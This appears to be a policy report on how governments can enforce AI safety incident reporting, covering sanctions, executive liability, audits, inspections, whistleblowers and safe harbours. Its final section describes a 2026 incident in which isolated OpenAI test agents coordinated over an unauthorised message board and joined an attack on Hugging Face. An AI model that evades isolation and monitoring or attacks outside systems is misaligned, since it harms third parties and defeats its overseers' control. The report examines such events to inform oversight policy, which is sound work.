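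Anthropic has an interest in the question because in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to both models stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1. The order was about who could use the models, not a missing report, but it suggests that the government will use whatever law is available if it has no purpose-built procedure. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still get around it by giving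 a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

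### Losing government contracts

Federal agencies can bar a company from new government contracts, usually for up to three years, if an official finds it more likely than not that the company has acted dishonestly or seriously broken a contract. The company gets notice and can argue its case before the ban becomes final. The ban is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, so deliberately hiding a dangerous test result could plausibly justify one.

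The threat of being barred from government contracts is weak against a company that sells mostly to private customers, and weaker still if the government depends on its product. An agency head can make exceptions for compelling reasons, and would probably do so if the agency relied on the company's model for its daily work.

Officials can also use exclusion to punish a company for something else. In 2026 the Pentagon used a different power to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company sued, arguing among other things that the decision violated its rights to free speech and due process, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, but an appeals court in Washington refused to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, MeriTalk reports. Excluding a company automatically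 when it ignores a written demand for a report would leave less room for such disputes than excluding it because of an official's general view of the company.

### Lawsuits by victims

A person harmed by a model can sue its developer for negligence, and the developer's failure to file a required safety report could help the plaintiff win. In California, violating a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Other states treat a violation as evidence of negligence or give it no special weight. The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow these suits, since it preserves state laws that don't target AI developers.

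Causation would be harder to prove, because the victim would have to show that a report would have prevented her injury, perhaps by leading the regulator to suspend the model in time. The unreported test result might be more useful, as it would show that the company knew of the danger and carried on. That could persuade a jury to add punitive damages, which can far exceed the civil penalty for not filing.

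A lawsuit of this kind needs a victim, so it does nothing about a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone. It also fails in the worst case. If a model helped kill 100,000 people and a court valued each life at $5 million, the developer would owe $500 billion, which few companies could pay.

Shareholders can also sue directors. Boeing's shareholders claimed that its board had failed to oversee aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

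### Fining, banning and docking executives

A civil fine on an executive affects her decisions only if she pays it herself. American law on bribing foreign officials forbids a company to pay a fine that a court imposes on one of its officers, and an AI law could copy that rule. The AI law should also forbid insurance against the fine and bonuses meant to reimburse it.

A ban on running companies is harder to pass on to an insurer than a financial penalty. British courts can already impose such a ban for not reporting, by disqualifying a director for up to five years for persistently failing to file company documents. Three defaults within five years are enough to prove persistence.

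American courts can bar people from serving as officers or directors after securities fraud, but only at public companies. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar in a March 2018 settlement with the SEC. She remained chief executive until June because Theranos was private. An AI law would need a ban that covered private companies and named the decisions a person could no longer make, such as approving a release. Otherwise a founder could resign as a director and give the same instructions as a consultant.

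Clawback rules make executives return pay they should not have received. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief can lose a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares, even if they did nothing wrong. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A similar rule for AI developers could take back whatever an executive earned from a launch that depended on concealing a safety result.

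Clawback alone does little to deter. An executive who protects $2 million by staying silent, and has a 20% chance of discovery, still expects to keep $1.6 million, so the law would need to add a fine.

A legislature could also make an executive certify each filing and impose a civil penalty if the certification is false. Under Anthropic's framework, a company would certify its compliance annually and name an accountable officer, but that officer would not have to sign anything. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, has stricter cybersecurity rules for financial companies. The top executive and the head of information security must both sign an annual form that either certifies compliance or admits that the company fell short, so they can sign truthfully in either case. In 2021 the department imposed a $3 million penalty on National Securities,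 a brokerage that had failed to report breaches and had wrongly certified its compliance.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain combined several of these sanctions after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers avoided blame by saying they didn't know what was happening or that a committee had decided. The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 for banks and later spread to most of the financial industry.

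Each bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role, and must send the regulator a statement of her responsibilities. It must also keep a map of responsibilities, so that every important task belongs to someone. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can take action against her by showing that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that before the regime began.

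The regulator can fine an individual, criticise her publicly, restrict what she does or ban her from the industry. Her employer is not allowed to pay the fine. She can take the case to an independent tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh.

When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, the system failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. He presumably didn't know the system would fail, but the regulator could fine him without proving that he did.

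Jes Staley's case is closer to a false safety report. As chief executive of Barclays, he approved a misleading 2019 letter to the Financial Conduct Authority about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Without a criminal trial, the authority decided to fine him and ban him from senior roles in finance. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set the fine at about £1.1 million.

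In the earlier example, a manager dismissed a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon, and the chief executive never heard of it. Under a similar regime for AI, the developer would have told the regulator in advance which executive was responsible for getting such results filed. After the missed deadline, the regulator would ask what that executive had done to prevent it. She would have a good defence if she had compared the test log with the filings every week and the manager had lied to her, but she would probably face a fine if she had just trusted each team to speak up.

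The British system depends on licensing. A bank cannot operate without permission, so its regulator can refuse to approve a manager. No American AI law gives a regulator that power over developers. A legislature could still require the statement of responsibilities and punish a failure to take reasonable steps, which would preserve much of the benefit without requiring a regulator to vet appointments.

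British regulators have brought few cases against senior managers, so there is little direct evidence of what the threat of a fine achieves. Approvals also take time, and a young AI company that reorganises every few months would find the paperwork a nuisance. But the burden seems small for perhaps a dozen rich companies with one or two named executives each.

### Starting gently

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining such tools in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator handles most cases at the base, by persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator returns to milder measures.

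They argued that a regulator's milder steps work because it can also impose a severe sanction. A company that knows the regulator can eventually close it has good reason to settle the matter in the first phone call. The regulator also needs intermediate steps. If it can only close a company or do nothing, it will usually do nothing, because closure is too harsh for a late form, and companies know it.

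For an AI developer that missed a deadline, the steps might look like this. The time limits are only illustrations.

| Step | What the regulator does | When it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the developer and asks for the report | No adequate answer within two days |
| 2 | Sends written questions that a named officer must answer | No adequate answer within a week |
| 3 | Seeks a daily penalty and a court order to file | The developer still hasn't filed after a month |
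| 4 | Seeks a fine or ban for the officer responsible | The company continues to resist |
| 5 | Bars new releases until the company files | Evidence that someone deliberately hid the result |
| 6 | Refers the case to prosecutors | |

A regulator would have to skip steps when people were in danger. For example, it should not spend a month sending letters while a model was attacking hospitals. Braithwaite accepts exceptions of this kind.

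Research on corporate crime has found that combinations of measures deter more reliably than punishment alone. This fits the theory but doesn't test whether the lower steps work because of the severe sanctions at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite also drew on Australian regulators, such as the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The banks may have behaved well because they feared the central bank, or because they had other reasons to stay on good terms with it.

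On this view, criminal liability is the last step, after the civil tools. American law already has a false-statement offence and lets judges jail people for contempt, so a new offence would mainly add the threat of prosecution for executives who knowingly withhold a report that nobody has asked for.

The objection is that prosecution fits badly at the top of a regulator's pyramid of escalating responses. The regulator cannot guarantee it, because a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and a jury may acquit. The threat of it can also make the milder steps less effective, because an engineer who would otherwise explain a failed test over the phone may leave that to the company's lawyers. Ayres and Braithwaite put the loss of a licence above criminal penalties. For AI developers, the top penalty could be a ban on new releases, which would cost them far more than a criminal fine and would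 not require the regulator to prove anyone's state of mind.

A release ban is a less credible threat when governments and hospitals rely on a developer's models, because officials may hesitate to block an upgrade that fixes security flaws, and the developer may count on that. Prosecuting one executive leaves the service running. The objection that prosecution discourages people from talking to the regulator is much stronger for careless or late filing, where the regulator needs them to keep talking, than for an executive who knowingly hid a deadly result and would not have reported it anyway.

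## Alternatives: audits, inspection powers, whistleblowers and protected reporting

A developer that hides a test result faces no penalty until someone else finds out. Auditors, inspectors and employees can make discovery more likely, and legal protection for prompt reports can make coming forward less risky than waiting.

Combining several ways of discovering a hidden incident reduces the penalty needed to deter hiding it. In the earlier example of an incident worth $10 million to hide, a 20% chance of discovery required a penalty above $50 million. Suppose instead that an auditor has a 30% chance of finding the incident, an employee has a 20% chance of revealing it and a government tester has a 10% chance of finding it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the three exposes the incident is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 50%, and a penalty of just over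 $20 million is enough. In practice the chances are linked, because all three would probably miss a result that only two executives knew about and nobody logged.

### Auditors and verifiers

An auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises, while an independent verifier, as the FRONTIER Act uses the term, also judges whether those promises were good enough.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier | California SB 813 verifier |
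|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Nobody |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result | Presumably the developer; regulations would cover conflicts of interest | The company under assessment, whatever the result |
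| Licence | None | None | From the Commerce Department | State designation, under criteria due by 2028 |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | No set schedule |
| What the government gets | A redacted report | A redacted report, and apparently an unredacted copy | The assessment report, when the developer gets it | A yearly account of the verifier's methods and funding |
| Duty to warn the government | None | None | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | None |

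Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the developer chooses the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require her to read it on site and forbid her to copy it or take notes.

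Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may redact whatever it must to protect public safety. That would cover a finding that a model can help make a biological weapon, so the state's copy could omit the report's most important finding. Officials who request the report are entitled under the act only to the redacted version. They might obtain the original in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

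An Illinois auditor could also approve a developer that had hidden an incident, because the audit covers the section of the act on safety plans and published reports, not the separate section that requires incident reports. The auditor would have to mention the hidden incident only if it also broke a rule covered by the audit, such as a promise in the developer's own plan.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have more power. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier could demand unredacted records, access to computer systems and interviews with staff, and a developer that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about any weaknesses. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate, and the opinion would go to the Commerce Department.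 If the verifier later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the department within seven days.

Under the bill, a verifier that lied would face lighter sanctions than a developer that lied. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, so the main sanction is losing the licence. Victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. However, prosecutors could use the existing false-statement offence against a verifier that knowingly put a false finding in a report to the department.

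California has chosen a voluntary audit system. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising verifiers of any AI system, but no company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A company might still hire one because a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm can consider the audit, although the audit does not settle the case. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Neither law is likely to expose a developer that wants to hide something, since the developer can decline an assessment.

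### Auditors who depend on their clients

The usual objection to audits is that an auditor won't be hard on a company that can replace her. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not solve this, because a developer can pay in full for a harsh report and hire someone else the next year. AI auditing may be especially vulnerable to this pressure, because an auditor with perhaps a dozen possible clients could go out of business after losing two.

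AI auditors can also depend on developers for access to models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. It might have reached the same conclusions if it had paid for the access itself, but few nonprofits could afford to spend that much on one investigation, and a company under investigation could refuse to provide free access next time.

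Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers, expects competition to improve their methods and wants the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves inadequate. Competition could also do harm, because developers choose their own verifiers and might prefer a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong incentive to be careful, but some of the failures that would trigger revocation are catastrophes. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

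There is better evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than testing a frontier model. Still, a legislature could copy the whole arrangement without much difficulty, because only a few developers would have to pay into the fund.

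A verifier's warning is also of limited use if nobody has to act on it. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to describe its response to a verifier's recommendations but does not clearly require it to carry them out. If the danger is serious but not yet imminent, the department may have a detailed report but no power to stop the model. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

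### Powers to inspect

One largely correct criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it compels developers to report incidents but gives the government no power to investigate them. An incident report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The Commerce Department could add questions by regulation, but it could not subpoena the company's messages or send its own staff to examine the logs. The bill's ban on false statements covers only the public reports on new models, not incident reports, so the department would have to rely on general criminal law if a developer lied about an incident.

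The department could investigate the largest developers indirectly. After an incident, it could order an extra assessment, which would let the verifier collect the logs and question the engineers. The department could then ask for the verifier's unredacted report and supporting material. This might take weeks, and it would not work for a smaller frontier developer, which would have no verifier.

An ordinary document demand would be simpler and could cover every developer. American courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's powers, the demand is reasonably specific and the documents are relevant. The agency does not have to show that the company probably broke the law, so it could ask for the log of every biological test since March without first receiving a tip.

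Inspectors can also visit without a tip. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, but a judge can grant one under a neutral plan for routine inspections. An AI regulator could use such a plan to check test records at random. If a developer had logged 1,000 tests and hidden one bad result, inspectors who chose 50 at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. Over four visits, with a fresh sample each time, the chance would rise to about 19%. With penalties at the EU's level, that could make hiding a $250 million launch problem unprofitable. Inspectors could raise their chances much further by concentrating on the most dangerous subjects.

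Of these powers, only government testing can reveal a result the developer never produced. If a company cut a test short, an audit of its records would not reveal the missing score, but a government team could run the full test itself. The team would need access to models before release and to models the company keeps for internal use. American testers currently get that access only if the developer agrees.

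People may be reluctant to talk to a regulator that both collects reports and punishes companies. American aviation partly separates these roles. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas, but it does not fine anyone, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The US government tried something similar for cyberattacks in 2022, when it set up a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order. That board had no subpoena power, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An AI board would be harder to abolish if Congress created it.

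### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things an auditor doesn't know to ask about. California's SB 53 protects "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague who can investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

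The second of these grounds covers a dangerous test result from an unreleased model, which the reporting duties often miss. A safety lead who reasonably considered the danger specific and substantial could still report it to the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and Wilson Sonsini notes that she can seek a court order and have her legal fees paid. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. Illinois has copied most of these rules.

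SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves many people out. A product engineer who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects her if she reports a violation of law but may not if she reports something dangerous but legal. The definition also excludes outside contractors, who run many safety tests. Nor does SB 53 protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, or who warns another company that a model has attacked it.

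The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it would not protect employees who do so. The longer draft that preceded it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover both employees and contractors across the industry. Someone dismissed for reporting a danger could complain to the Department of Labor and win back their job and twice their lost pay, and companies could not make workers sign these rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by October 2026.

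The ban on signing rights away matters because AI companies have used contracts to keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the press reported it. An engineer whose shares are worth millions may care more about keeping them than about getting her job back.

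### Paying for information

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who report securities fraud. A person whose original information leads to a case with penalties above $1 million can claim between 10% and 30% of the money collected. She can report anonymously if a lawyer acts for her. The SEC pays more for useful help and less if she took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report it. If an employee tells her own company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as made on the day she told the company.

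In the year to September 2024 the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers, which brought the total since its whistleblower programme began to more than $2.2 billion for 444 people. The amounts vary widely, and one award in 2023 was worth $279 million.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a long-standing law let them claim part of the money the government recovered, and 14% of those in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs in other ways, including how much the government spends on it. Still, the gap is large, even though speaking up in health care can end a career.

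The SEC's formula would work badly with the penalties in current AI laws. California's maximum penalty for one violation does not exceed the SEC's $1 million threshold, so a whistleblower who exposed a single violation would get nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, she could get a large award, but she would get more by waiting. If she exposed a hidden incident when the report was ten days late, the penalty could be $10 million and her minimum share $1 million. At 57 days late, her minimum share would be $5.7 million. An AI law could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for each type of incident, with a bonus for reporting quickly.

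### Protecting those who report

The states already keep incident reports confidential, but confidentiality mainly protects a company from the press and its competitors. In Illinois, a developer must send its incident report to the Attorney General, who can also sue the developer. The act does not stop the Attorney General from using the report as evidence, so a company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible.

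A legislature could add two further protections. One is a limit on use, which stops the government from introducing the report as evidence against its author but lets it prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The other is a safe harbour, which removes the penalty for a late or mistaken report if the developer corrects it quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model statute, includes a narrow safe harbour. A developer that had substantially complied in good faith would not be in violation because of technical defects, such as a page missing from a safety plan, if it fixed them within 30 days of discovering them. The provision would not excuse failure to report an incident.

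The Environmental Protection Agency has run a broader scheme since 1995. A company that discovers its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and normally fixes it within 60 days can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the scheme doesn't cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm.

Under one possible safe harbour for AI incidents, a developer would send a short notice within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred, preserve the relevant logs and file a full account within 30 days. In return, it would face no penalty for any earlier delay it did not know about, and the government could not use the notice itself to prove that the developer or its staff broke the law. The table applies these rules to particular cases.

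| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer reports on time, gets some facts wrong and corrects them | Protected |
| Staff overlook an incident for two months, then report it within 72 hours of finding it | Protected |
| An engineer causes an incident by mistake and reports it promptly | The engineer is protected, even if her employer delays |
| An executive knows for two months, then reports before anyone asks | Lower penalty for the company, no protection for the executive |
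| The developer knows, and reports only after a regulator asks | Not protected |
| The report contains a deliberate lie, or someone has deleted the logs | Not protected |

The protection must not extend to the danger being reported. A developer that reported a model planning attacks should still have to obey an order to suspend it, and victims should still be able to sue. Otherwise a company could release a reckless product and avoid the consequences by reporting it. The fourth case in the table is the hardest. With full immunity, executives could safely wait to see whether anyone notices, but with no reduction in the penalty, an executive who had already waited a week would have a strong reason never to report.

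The unused safe harbour for carmakers suggests that the protection also has to cover other offences that the report might reveal. A federal agency's promise would not bind state prosecutors, or even the Justice Department, unless Congress wrote it into the statute, so a company could not safely rely on the promise alone.

Antitrust law shows how to make a safe harbour more attractive. The Justice Department does not prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, so each member fears that another will confess first. A single AI developer has no such partners, but it would have a similar reason to report quickly if employees could claim a reward for going to the regulator and the developer lost its protection once one of them had done so.

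### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is a useful test case because the published reports give fairly precise dates. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
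|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
| About July 21 | OpenAI gives its first public account | 10 |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, publish full reports | 46 |

The victim told the public before the developer knew it was involved. A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference. If OpenAI's discovery on July 20 was its first good reason to suspect its agents, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 23, after OpenAI had already told the public. California probably had no right to a report, since nobody was hurt. The agents' secret message board might have counted as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring,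 but even then OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report.

An audit before July might have helped most. An auditor who tested whether supposedly isolated agents could reach each other might have found the weakness before the agents did. One who only compared OpenAI's paperwork with its safety plan would probably have missed it.

A power to demand information could have saved a few days. On July 16, a regulator could have asked every large developer whether its systems had connected to Hugging Face's servers that week and required a reply within 48 hours. OpenAI would then have had to search its records by July 18, two days before it made the discovery, though this assumes the regulator suspected AI agents rather than human hackers. The power would have mattered more afterwards, when the public waited 37 days for the full reports and METR relied on OpenAI's help to write its own. Government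 investigators could have demanded the messages in July.

If nobody at OpenAI knew about the incident before July 20, the company and its employees had nothing to report, so neither a whistleblower award nor a safe harbour would have led to earlier disclosure. They would have mattered if an engineer had noticed odd network traffic on July 12 and kept quiet for fear of blame.

The earliest useful warning could have come from Hugging Face, perhaps as soon as it noticed the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act would let victims report incidents through the same confidential channel as developers. But the department would have to review every developer's report, while it could leave reports from the public, including victims, unread.
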